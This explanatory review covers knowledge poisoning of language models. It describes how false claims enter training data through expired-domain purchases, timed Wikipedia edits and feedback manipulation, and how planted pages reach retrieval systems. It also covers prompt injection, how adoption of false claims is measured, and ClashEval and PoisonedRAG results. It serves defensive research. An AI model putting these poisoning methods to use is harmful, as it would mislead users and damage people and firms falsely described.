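# Knowledge poisoning of language models: when false information is adopted, and how that depends on what the model knows

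## What is knowledge poisoning, and how does false information reach a model?

Knowledge poisoning means planting false information in a language model's training data, or in the sources it consults while answering, so that the model adopts the falsehood and repeats it or acts on it. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people now ask them many of the factual questions they once typed into a search engine. Much of the text these models train on or consult comes from the open web, where almost anyone can publish.

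### Weights and context

A model's answer draws on its weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. In pre-training, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the raw internet data for this stage as large in quantity and low in quality, and the material for later stages as small in quantity and high in quality. The later stages include instruction tuning, which trains the base model on example requests and answers to turn it into an assistant, and further training on people's judgements of its replies. Some developers also train a finished base model to predict the next word in new text, which researchers call continual pre-training.

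A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights, without looking anything up. This knowledge stops at the training cutoff, the date when the training data ends. It is also thin for long-tail facts, which appear rarely in the data.

The context is all the text the model receives while answering: the question, any documents a program has fetched, and any tool results. A knowledge conflict occurs when the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Competing evidence is true information, in the context or in the weights, on the same point as a false claim.

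Most fetched documents reach a model through some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design that Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

- **Store.** They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, and an encoder turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content.
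- **Search.** A second encoder turned the question into a vector of the same kind. The system scored each passage *z* against the question *x* by multiplying the two vectors together: p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z)·q(x)).
- **Rank.** It kept only the highest-scoring passages, five or ten of them during training.
- **Answer.** A language model read the question together with each passage, and the system weighted the candidate answers *y* by the passages' scores: p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z).

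The score in the second step measures how well a passage fits the question, not whether the passage is true. Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the stored documents updates what the system can answer without retraining, and a poisoner exploits this. The weights still matter, because on one standard set of questions the system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

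Current products search the live web or a company's files and usually paste several documents into the context at once, but the sequence is much the same.

### One false claim, three routes

Suppose a small manufacturer, Tarnbrook Valves (an invented firm), is solvent, but a web page states that it filed for bankruptcy in March 2024. A few trade directories and a local newspaper mention the company without discussing its finances.

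A false sentence on a web page can reach a model when a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects the page. A developer then includes the crawl in a training set and trains the model to predict the false sentence along with trillions of other words. For years, researchers studying poisoning assumed that an attacker's material was already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider could get it there.

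The first, split-view poisoning, is possible because many large datasets are only lists of web addresses. Each user downloads the content separately, and by then some of the domains have expired and are for sale. Carlini and colleagues calculated that a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections of captioned pictures, for $60. They bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets, served nothing from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have contaminated.

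The second, frontrunning, concerns Wikipedia, which supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential early language model. Training sets use copies of Wikipedia made on a predictable schedule. If an attacker adds the bankruptcy claim to Tarnbrook's article shortly before the article is copied, the copy will contain the claim even if an editor removes it from Wikipedia within the hour. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that timed edits could have altered the copies of 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They expected limits on the rate of edits and bans on IP addresses, which identify an editor's internet connection, to keep any real attacker below these figures.

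These findings measure whether an attacker could get false data into a training set. Carlini and colleagues edited no article and poisoned no public dataset, and when they searched two of the image collections for signs that someone else had bought domains to do so, they found none. They privately trained a model on doctored data, but it was an image classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model would learn a false sentence about a valve company. In response to the warning, the maintainers of six of the datasets now publish digital fingerprints of their images, so that a downloader can discard any that have changed. This check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A general crawl of the web has no trusted original to compare against,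 and Tarnbrook's false page would most likely enter the training data through such a crawl, without any special technique.

**From web page to search result to answer.** False information can reach a model through search without changing its weights. A supplier asks an assistant whether Tarnbrook is creditworthy. The search step finds only one page on Tarnbrook's finances, so that page ranks first. The program adds the page, with its false bankruptcy claim, to the model's context before the model writes its answer. The claim affects the answer only if the system retrieves it and the model then answers from it (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024, *PoisonedRAG*).

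A false page can affect answers through search as soon as a search engine indexes it, and it stops doing so when it drops out of the index. A false claim learned in training appears only with the next model, and taking down the original page does not remove it from the weights.

**From user feedback to later training.** Many chatbots let users rate replies with a thumbs up or down, and developers use some of these ratings in later training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could plant a false claim this way. A simulated user prompted a model in a way that sometimes led it to state a chosen falsehood, then rewarded it whenever it did. In Tarnbrook's case, someone would prompt the assistant to mention the bankruptcy and approve each reply that did.

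The results depend heavily on how the model is questioned. With 200 poisoned examples in a training set of 2,000, the share of two-option questions on which the model picked a false statement about an imaginary animal rose from 5% to 65%. For false financial headlines, the share rose from 34% to 80.7%. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions instead ("What is a Wag?"), the model answered as it would have before the attack. False content appeared in open answers only in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, and only in 16% of those answers. The models were also small, with seven billion parameters, so the experiment shows that false information can reach a model by this route but gives little evidence of how strong the effect would be in a commercial product. In the two-option tests, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the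 data, a pattern that Souly and colleagues had also reported in 2025 for poisoned training data more generally.

### Backdoors, injected instructions and invented errors

The word "poisoning" covers much more than false facts. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that researchers use the word inconsistently. Some mean only tampering with training data, while others include giving the victim a finished model that the attacker has trained.

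Much of the work they review concerns backdoors, in which an attacker trains the model to misbehave when a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its input. In early attacks on language models the trigger was a meaningless string such as "cf". Without the trigger the model behaves normally, which makes the tampering hard to notice. Knowledge poisoning needs no trigger: if the model adopts the Tarnbrook claim, it may mention the bankruptcy to anyone who asks about the firm. A false fact may also have to displace a true one, whereas a backdoor attaches new behaviour to a string that the model has no reason to connect with anything. Findings about how easily backdoors enter a model therefore can't be applied to false facts without a separate test.

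Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for any assistant reading it to recommend a rival of Tarnbrook's. NIST explains that the attack works because models receive data and instructions through the same channel and can confuse one with the other. The sentence "Tarnbrook filed for bankruptcy in March 2024" contains no instruction. A model that ignored every instruction in a retrieved document would still have to decide whether to use that sentence, because the purpose of retrieval is to use the facts in documents.

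The term "knowledge poisoning" sometimes covers more than false information. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 42 of the 64 attack papers they collected under "knowledge poisoning", but they sort attacks by where the attacker first intervenes. Their category includes any malicious content inserted before retrieval, including documents that carry commands or make a system refuse to answer. Fewer than 42 of the papers are therefore about false facts.

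Models also produce falsehoods that nobody planted, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that standard training produces some of them even when every sentence in the training data is true. These errors occur with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When one leading open model of the time was asked three times for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

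Unlike a hallucination, a poisoned answer has a basis in the training data or the context. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a little-known company is the sort of subject on which a model might invent a bankruptcy unprompted. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, for example, the model favoured the false headline 34% of the time before any poisoning. To attribute an error to planted text, a researcher therefore needs a comparison, ideally a matched control, which is a model trained or tested in the same way with the true statement in place of the false one.

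### Planted errors and errors that are simply there

The bankruptcy claim could also be a mistake by a reporter who confused Tarnbrook Valves with an insolvent firm of a similar name. Kalai and colleagues assume that any large training corpus contains errors and half-truths, and so does the web that search tools consult. If the wording is the same, a planted falsehood and an honest mistake present the model with the same problem, because the author's motive is not part of the text. Experiments with planted falsehoods are therefore also evidence about how models handle ordinary mistakes.

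Intent affects which falsehoods reach a model, and how often. Honest errors tend to be scattered. Carlini and colleagues note that large neural networks tolerate a lot of random noise in their training data, but that a very small amount of coordinated falsehood can produce a specific mistake. Someone who wants Tarnbrook to look bankrupt can repeat the claim on twenty sites and word each page to match the questions a supplier would ask.

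### Where the question comes from

The study of knowledge conflicts began with the worry that models would rely on memorised answers instead of the text they were given. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and swapped the answer for another name of the same kind. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. Models ignored the altered passage in up to 20% of cases with some training data and up to 75% with other data, and larger models gave the memorised answer more often than smaller ones. Longpre and colleagues regarded this as a defect because they wanted systems to keep up with a changing world by relying on what they read. Training on altered passages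 almost eliminated the problem.

The model that answered "Germany" did well at resisting poisoning, and the fix would have made it easier to deceive. Since then, the aim of resisting false information in documents has conflicted with the aim of using new information from them. A model that always relies on its context will accept a false page about Tarnbrook, but if it always relies on its weights, it will reject true news from after its training cutoff. Later research also studied conflicts between retrieved documents, which *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) treats as a separate line of work from conflicts between documents and memory.

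Security researchers began by studying how an attacker could get false text to a model. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could tamper with web-scale training sets. Attacks on retrieval also existed before 2024. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, had crafted strings of random characters that a search step would fetch for all sorts of questions, but these strings could not make a model give a chosen answer. In 2024 PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, used readable false passages that a system would both retrieve and answer from, and many similar attacks followed. These studies established that false text can reach a model, but its effects varied widely, which raises the question of why the same model accepts one false claim and rejects another. The claim about Taiwan in 1917 contradicts a fact found in thousands of a model's training documents, whereas the Tarnbrook bankruptcy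 contradicts nothing in its training data.

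## How do researchers measure whether a model has adopted a false claim?

A planted falsehood can fail because it never reached the model, or because the model received it and still answered correctly. It can also appear to succeed on a question the model would have got wrong anyway. The usual measures count these cases differently, mainly because they use different denominators, so the same experiment can produce very different percentages.

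### Five measures, one experiment

Suppose researchers plant a false answer to each of 100 questions. The model answers 60 of them correctly without outside text. The false text reaches the model on 80 questions, including 50 of those 60, and the model adopts the false answer on 40, including 15 of the 60. For one question, the researchers also record the log-probabilities the model assigns to the two answers, which are −1.2 for the true answer and −0.4 for the false one.

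| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | adoptions ÷ all attempted attacks = 40/100 | 40% |
| Adoption rate | adoptions ÷ questions on which the false text reached the model = 40/80 | 50% |
| Override rate | the adoption rate on questions the model knew = 15/50 | 30% |
| Rise in error rate | error rate after the attack − error rate before it = 55% − 40% | 15 points |
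| Log-likelihood difference | log p(true) − log p(false) = −1.2 − (−0.4) | −0.8 |

The 55% assumes that the 15 overridden answers are the only ones to change between right and wrong.

The attack success rate measures the whole system, from the planting of the text to the answer. An operator needs this figure to judge how vulnerable a product is, but it doesn't show why attacks fail. In 20 of the 60 failures in the example, the planted text never reached the model, while in the other 40 it did.

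*GuardRAG* (2026), a test of a defence for retrieval systems, uses the measure in this sense and counts every question, whether or not the system retrieved the planted text. Other papers use the same name for different measures. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, counts only questions that the system answers correctly when its documents are clean, which excludes attacks that replace one wrong answer with another. Korn's measure is not an override rate, because the system may have found the right answer in a document rather than in the model's weights. Attack success rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

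*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the adoption rate to agents, which are models that can call tools such as a web search and decide what to do next. It measures how often planted content ends up in the final answer when a tool has returned it. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studies agents that look for security flaws. These agents produce a plan of action, so the paper counts an adoption when the plan depends on a claim found only in the planted document.

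### Missing knowledge and misplaced trust

The 50% adoption rate in the example averages two very different rates. The model adopted 15 falsehoods on the 50 questions whose answers it knew (30%) and 25 on the other 30 (83%). A model with the same two rates that knew only 20 of the 80 answers would adopt 6 falsehoods on those 20 questions and 50 on the remaining 60, for an overall adoption rate of 70%. Its overall rate would be higher only because it knew fewer of the answers.

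A model that has no information about a subject, such as Tarnbrook's finances, can reasonably rely on the text it is given. The override rate therefore counts only cases in which the model abandons a correct answer it could have given without that text. In the web-search tests by Yang and colleagues, the mean override rate was 56.4%, compared with a mean adoption rate of 68.0%.

The override rate depends on how researchers decide what a model knows. Yang and colleagues ask each question three times without tools and treat it as known if at least two answers are correct. A model that gets a question right half the time will pass this test half the time, so some "known" answers are close to guesses. Prior confidence, the probability a model gives its own answer before it sees any outside text, measures knowledge on a scale instead of sorting questions into known and unknown.

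The threshold also makes it harder to compare models. For a better-informed model, more obscure facts will count as known, and its confidence in them may be low. It could then have a higher override rate than a weaker model, even if it resists false claims better on every fact that both models know.

A model can sometimes be reasonable to override its own answer with a page's claim, because some facts change and the page may look more recent than the model's training data. Yang and colleagues label each question by how quickly its answer changes, so researchers can examine the unchanging facts separately.

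### Matched controls

The rise in error rate is simple to compute, because a grader only has to decide whether each answer is right. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that Peng and colleagues used error rates in 2025 to study models trained on false statements. In the example above, the measure misses the 25 adoptions on questions the model already got wrong. It can also overcount adoptions, because a model may make new errors unrelated to the planted claim.

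Some of these errors come from the training itself, which can damage a model even when every sentence is true. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For each poisoned model, they trained a control from the same starting point on true sentences, matched in number and order. In one set of runs, two control models answered every direct question about the capitals correctly but failed most of the two-option decisions that they had to write out. Without the controls, a researcher who saw the same failures in a poisoned model would have blamed the false sentences.

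A control makes it possible to split a change in accuracy into two parts:

Acc(poisoned) − Acc(base) = [Acc(control) − Acc(base)] + [Acc(poisoned) − Acc(control)]

The effect of further training on true text is Acc(control) − Acc(base), and the added effect of the falsehoods is Acc(poisoned) − Acc(control). On a broad test of 14,042 exam-style questions, models trained on false claims about capitals scored 4.39 points lower than the base model, while the controls scored 4.08 points lower. The 0.31-point difference between the poisoned and control models is small enough to be due to chance.

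Even two models trained on the same true text will sometimes disagree, because training involves random choices. To measure this, Tian and Rizoiu trained a second truthful model, B, alongside the first, A. They write T(X,Y) for the share of cases in which a given outcome from model X, such as the true capital, becomes another given outcome from model Y, such as the planted one. With P for the poisoned model, the effect of the falsehoods is

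T_excess = T(A,P) − ½[T(A,B) + T(B,A)]

Suppose 12% of answers change from true to the planted falsehood between truthful model A and poisoned model P. If 2% change that way between the two truthful models when compared in one direction, and 4% in the other, subtracting the 3% average leaves 9 percentage points due to the falsehoods.

Studies of retrieved text can use a simpler control by asking the same question without the planted text. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) score how far each answer leans towards the attacker's goal, from 0 to 1. Even without planted text, the average score was 0.106. It was highest on health questions, where the reference answers were more cautious than current clinical guidelines. They therefore subtract each model's clean score from its score under attack. The adjusted score also picks up partial effects that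 a yes-or-no count misses. For the most successful type of attack, 15% of the cases counted as failures still moved the score by at least 0.3.

The planted answer also has to be false. Korn removed 229 questions from a standard test set because their supposedly false answers were also valid. A language model identified these questions, and Korn did not check its output by hand.

### Scoring two answers or reading a free one

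A model's preference can shift a long way before its answer changes. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, track the shift with the log-likelihood difference:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

A positive value means the model prefers the true answer. Log-probabilities of −1.2 for the true answer and −0.4 for the false one correspond to probabilities of about 0.30 and 0.67, so the false answer gets 0.67/(0.30 + 0.67), or about 69%, of their combined probability. Tian and Rizoiu use a similar measure. In one of their models, the average margin in favour of the truth shrank from 18.4 to 0.15 on facts where it still preferred the true answer, so a count of right answers would have shown no change.

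The 69% depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it is not the chance that the model will write the false answer. Log-probabilities of −11.2 and −10.4 would also give 69%, although the model would then write either answer only a few times in 100,000.

The length of the answers also matters. A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and Churina and colleagues add up the logarithms of these probabilities. They write that this makes answers of different lengths comparable, but every extra token lowers the total. For their direct questions, Tian and Rizoiu average the logarithms per token instead. The two methods can rank the same answers differently. If a true answer has one token with a log probability of −1.2 and a false answer has three tokens at −0.5 each, the true answer scores higher when the logarithms are added (−1.2 against −1.5),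 but the false one scores higher when they are averaged (−0.5 against −1.2). Few of the answers in *Layer of Truth* have more than one token, so the problem is small there.

Differences close to zero also need caution because a model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text from one run to the next. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes a way to measure this variation by running the same prompts repeatedly in batches with other questions. Churina and colleagues checked that their overall trends held when they allowed a small margin around zero.

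A forced choice between two options, like the log-likelihood difference, rules out every other answer. It is easy to grade and sensitive to small effects, but it can detect a change that no user would notice. For instance, the feedback attack by Hillel and colleagues strongly shifted the model's choices between two options but did not change its open answers. Comparing two answers can also miss an effect. Tian and Rizoiu found free answers that asserted the false capital even though the model gave the true capital a higher score.

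Free-form answers are closer to what users see, but researchers have to decide how to classify them. Churina and colleagues label an answer correct if it matches the true answer, poisoned if it matches the planted one, and ambiguous otherwise. *GuardRAG* searches for the planted answer anywhere in the response, so "One site reports that Tarnbrook filed for bankruptcy, but I found no court record of it" would count as a success for the attacker. Tian and Rizoiu reject string matching because a model asked for a capital can name both the true one and the false one. They use six labels, including one for conflicting assertions and one for declining to answer.

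*SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports several success rates for the same attack. The loosest requires only that the planted answer appear in the response. A stricter one requires a grading model to find that the response endorses the answer, and the strictest requires the endorsement to persist across three rewordings of the question.

### How reliable are model graders?

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many researchers have another language model grade them. To check their grader, Yang and colleagues had three people label 200 search responses and compared the majority label with the grader's. The two agreed on 197. Agreement alone can mislead, because only 31 of the 200 responses were adoptions and a grader that never reported one would have agreed on 169. The grader's mistakes are more informative, because all three were adoptions it missed. The 28 adoptions it reported were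 all real, so the published adoption rates for search are more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

Korn's grader had the harder task of recognising when a system had detected a contradiction between its documents. Only about 48.5% of the cases it reported were real.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for a grader's errors. They write about grading answers as correct, but the algebra is the same for adoption. Let θ be the true adoption rate, q₁ the share of real adoptions that the grader catches, and q₀ the share of other answers that it correctly clears. On average it will report the rate

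p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a true adoption rate of 10% gives a measured rate of 36%, because the grader wrongly flags 30% of the many answers that did not adopt the false claim. The correction recovers the true 10%. When the true rate is above 75%, the same grader undercounts adoptions.

For the grader that Yang and colleagues used, q₁ is 28/31 and q₀ is 1, so correcting a reported adoption rate of 50% would raise it to about 55%. This correction is imprecise because it relies on only 31 cases. Lee and colleagues provide confidence intervals that account for uncertainty from both the human-labelled sample and the test.

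The correction becomes unstable when a grader does little better than chance, because q₀ + q₁ − 1 is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also shows that a grader can be much better at judging one model's answers than another's. On biology questions, one grader's value of q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.38 for answers from a Qwen model and 0.09 for answers from a Gemma model. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models put the wrong model ahead with high apparent confidence. A study that compares adoption rates across models therefore needs human-labeled answers from each model.

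Researchers can also check a grader on clean runs, where nobody planted a false claim. Any clean run graded as a success must be a mistake or a coincidence. Chen and colleagues found one such case in 572 clean runs, on a question about vitamin D, and corrected it by hand. Their grader was also one of the models under test, which could have biased its verdicts, but a model from another company gave the same verdict on every case in a sample.

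Human labels can also be unreliable. Two people who labelled answers for Tian and Rizoiu agreed on 656 of 660 responses about capitals, but on only 126 of 240 longer texts when judging whether the text responded to the question. Tian and Rizoiu reported no results that depended on the second label.

### Single and repeated runs

A test can give different results when researchers repeat it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one version of a system led another by 5.4 points in a single run. With repeated runs, the lead shrank to 0.35 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.74. Across 60,000 attempts at a standard set of programming tasks, single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

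Adoption rates may vary by a different amount than programming scores do, but some published differences between attacks are no larger than the variation in those scores. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents an attack that beat its strongest rival by 0 to 4 points on one set of questions and by 7 to 11 on another. Each figure comes from one run, and the paper does not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

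What researchers need to repeat depends on where chance affects the result. Yang and colleagues ran their main tests three times and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the questions. When the false text is in the training data, chance also affects the training, and asking one trained model more questions doesn't reduce that variation. Tian and Rizoiu therefore treat each separately trained model as one observation, however many questions it answers. They trained three models on the same misleading posts about Australian bushfires, and the false story appeared in 5, 2 and 8 of the 12 answers each model gave.

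### Forced and natural exposure

Researchers can give the model the false text directly or rely on a search step to retrieve it. In the worked example, the text reached the model on 80% of questions and the model adopted the claim on 50% of those, giving an attack success rate of 40%. If researchers supply the text on every question, the attack success rate equals the adoption rate. This isolates how the model responds to the text, but it doesn't show how often a user would encounter the falsehood. If a real search engine returned the planted page for 2% of questions, the same 50% adoption rate would give an attack success rate of 1%. That estimate assumes the model is as likely to adopt the claim on those questions as it was in the worked example.

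Park and colleagues first handed the planted document to the agent, then added it to a copy of a collection of 8,651 security write-ups and let the agent search. They recorded the document's rank in the search results and the reason for each failure, so they could tell whether the search had missed the document or the agent had read and rejected it. The search test was partly artificial because they withheld true write-ups when they wanted the planted one to have no competition.

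Many experiments mix the two conditions. Yang and colleagues let agents choose their own queries for a real search service but rewrote the results. Every altered set of results contained the false value, and the researchers dropped any result that still contained the true one. Their adoption rates therefore apply when the search gives the agent no true answer to compare with the false one. Korn, by contrast, kept only questions for which the search normally finds a correct document in its top ten results, so the system usually had competing evidence. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker already has text in the search results, and they replace the top result or the top three.

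Some studies examine only the search step. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures whether planted documents enter the results and push out genuine ones, but not what the model then does with them. In the *ToxicRAG* experiments, however, two older attacks, including PoisonedRAG by Zou and colleagues, were often better than ToxicRAG at getting planted text into the top results but usually changed fewer answers.

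## When a retrieved text contradicts what the model knows, which one wins?

A reader who can't tell that a page is false should still not believe it completely. Probability theory gives a rule for how far the page should change the reader's mind:

odds after reading = odds before reading × weight of the source

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. A source's weight is how many times more likely the source is to make a claim when the claim is true than when it is false. If a question has only two possible answers, a source that is right ten times for every mistake has a weight of 10.

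Suppose a model gives the true answer a 95% probability and then reads a page of weight 10 that supports the false one. Its odds in favour of the truth start at 95/5, or 19 to 1. Dividing them by the page's weight leaves 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 66%, so the model should keep the true answer. A model that starts at 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1. The same page cuts them to 0.15 to 1, or about 13%, so this model should give up the true answer. After reading a page of this weight, a model should keep the true answer only if it started above about 91%.

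The plausibility of the false claim also matters. A model might assign a probability of 60% to a maximum dose of 30 mg, 6% to 45 mg and 0.06% to 300 mg. A page of weight 10 that states 45 mg makes that dose as probable as 30 mg. If the page states 300 mg instead, 30 mg should still be a hundred times more probable.

If models follow this rule, they will adopt a falsehood less often when they are confident or when the claim is far-fetched. They will not treat copies of one page as separate evidence, and a page's style will affect them only as far as it indicates reliability.

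### Altering true passages by degrees

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They asked each question first on its own and then with a passage in which they had altered the answer by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by one of ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They altered names and places in three ways, so "Bob Green" might become the similar "Rob Greene", the invented "Bilgorn Grevalle" or the absurd "Blob Lawnface". They also supplied the unaltered passages, so a model could not do well by always ignoring the passage.

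The first three columns of results below cover questions the model answered correctly on its own and then saw with a false passage, so the first of these columns is the override rate. The last column covers questions the model got wrong on its own and then saw with a true passage.

| Model | Adopted the false answer | Kept the true answer | Gave some other answer | Adopted the true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
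| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 16% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 12% | 86% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 21% | 26% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 7% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 14% | 84% |

The override rate of over 60% in the abstract of *ClashEval* applies only to GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. All six models adopted true passages more often than false ones, so they did not simply copy whatever they read.

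Without a passage, Claude Opus answered 46.3% of questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 46.7%, but GPT-4o gave up its correct answers about twice as often. A difference in knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, which probably comes from how much weight each model gave to the passage.

Models were less likely to adopt larger alterations, as the odds rule predicts. Without a passage, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation, as 20 mg. The correct figure in the test was 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted passages that stated 30 mg or 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the passage stated 3, 12 or 300 mg. For names and places, some of the apparent resistance may occur because an absurd alteration can leave enough of the true name for a model to reconstruct it. When a passage named a tennis player as "Sandy Bubbleyumya", GPT-4o correctly answered "Sandy Gumulya",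 although it had named a different player before it read the passage.

As predicted, models also followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their unaided answers. Wu and colleagues tested this on the three models whose token probabilities are available. They averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each unaided answer and sorted the answers into ten bands of confidence. In all six subject areas, the rate of following the passage fell as confidence rose, with fitted slopes between −0.1 and −0.45. At the steepest slope, the rate fell 4.5 points for every ten-point rise in confidence.

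A reader who followed the odds rule could produce slopes as shallow as these. Suppose the reader gives each answer with a frequency equal to its final probability. A line fitted to ten equal bands of confidence would then have a slope of about −0.6 if the passage had a weight of 10, and about −0.1 if it had a weight of 100. The slopes in *ClashEval* are therefore roughly what we should expect from readers who treat a single passage as very reliable.

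Part of that trust comes from the instructions that developers give the model. The standard prompt in *ClashEval* told models to use the retrieved text to answer. When Wu and colleagues instead told GPT-4 to consider the text but use its own judgement, it followed the text less often, and its confidence in its own answer had more effect on whether it did. An instruction to rely strictly on the text had the opposite effect.

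Wu and colleagues then used the probabilities to choose between the model's answers with and without the passage, keeping the one with the higher average token probability. Among cases where either the model or the passage was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. But the comparison was unfair because the probabilities of the two kinds of answer were distributed very differently. Ranking each answer against others of its own kind, then comparing the ranks, raised accuracy to 75.4%. The same method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 53.9% to 70.1% and Llama-3's from 50.0% to 64.9%.

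The ranking method also made the models more likely to keep a wrong answer when the passage was true. GPT-4o did this about four times as often as before, and Llama-3 about nine times as often. The method was still much more accurate than choosing at random when to go back to the unaided answer. Random choice, set so that the model rejected true passages equally often, gave an accuracy of only 57.5%.

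*ClashEval* contains far more errors than ordinary search results, so its rates do not predict how often users see false answers. It also mostly tested one passage at a time, whereas a retrieval system usually supplies several.

### Several documents at once

In PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack, Zou and colleagues planted five false texts for each target question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million genuine texts. Even when the attacker knew nothing about the search component, the attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions across eight models and three question sets. Nearly all of the five texts retrieved per question were planted, so the model seldom saw any competing evidence. The prompt also told it to answer from the retrieved texts or say that it didn't know. The questions included some that the models might not have known, so these rates don't measure how often false texts override what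 a model knows.

The attack succeeded less often when some of the five texts were genuine. It succeeded on 44% to 54% of questions with one planted text, 78% to 84% with three, and 99% or more with five.

By the odds rule, one false text should almost never outweigh four true ones. If each has a weight of 10 and all are independent, the four true texts multiply the odds of the truth by 10,000 and the false text divides them by 10. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a genuine text on the right subject may not contain the answer, while the planted text stated its answer outright. With only genuine texts, the system answered 70% to 83% of the target questions correctly. Even when the system retrieved 50 texts and only about five were planted, the attack succeeded on 41% of the questions in one set.

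Wu and colleagues found that more documents can also help a model resist false information. When they added four related documents to the altered passage, GPT-4o's override rate fell from 58% to 38%, and Claude Opus's fell from 29% to 24%. The extra documents also made both models less likely to adopt a true passage when their own answer was wrong. That rate fell from 90% to 87% for GPT-4o and from 90% to 78% for Claude Opus.

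Zou and colleagues also examined why some of their attacks failed. Sometimes the system had retrieved a genuine text alongside the planted ones. In other cases every text was planted, but one of them mentioned the true answer, and the model gave that answer. For example, one planted text said that the acetate ion was now called the "sulfate ion", but it placed the change in a "new, chemically-revised universe" and mentioned the usual name. GPT-3.5 answered "acetate ion". Zou and colleagues note that other researchers have observed the same behaviour and call it "parametric bias", a tendency to favour what the model already knows. But GPT-3.5 could have taken the right name from the text, so we can't tell from this example whether it relied on its own knowledge.

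**Copies of the same claim.** Five planted texts by one author are not five independent witnesses. For sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, a standard result makes k reports worth only

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If someone repeats the Tarnbrook bankruptcy on twenty sites and the correlation is 0.9, the twenty pages together are worth about 1.1 independent pages. With exact copies, where ρ is 1, they are worth one.

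In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested whether recent models make this adjustment. They created 2,976 small puzzles, each about an unknown fact that was either true or false. Two sources gave three reports each, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The reports from one source ranged from fully independent to identical. The prompt stated the reliability, the degree of dependence and the origin of each report, so every puzzle had one correct probability.

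When all three reports from a source agreed, their correct combined weight fell from that of three independent reports to that of one as the reports became more dependent on each other. At the two middle levels of dependence, the correct weights were 1.70 and 1.27 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched both almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the reports too much weight at every level, and counted three identical reports as 2.9 independent ones. If the two possibilities started out equally likely, that weighting would make a reader 86% sure after three copies of one report, when the correct figure is 65%. At the middle levels, GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability, giving three agreeing reports less weight than a single one deserved.

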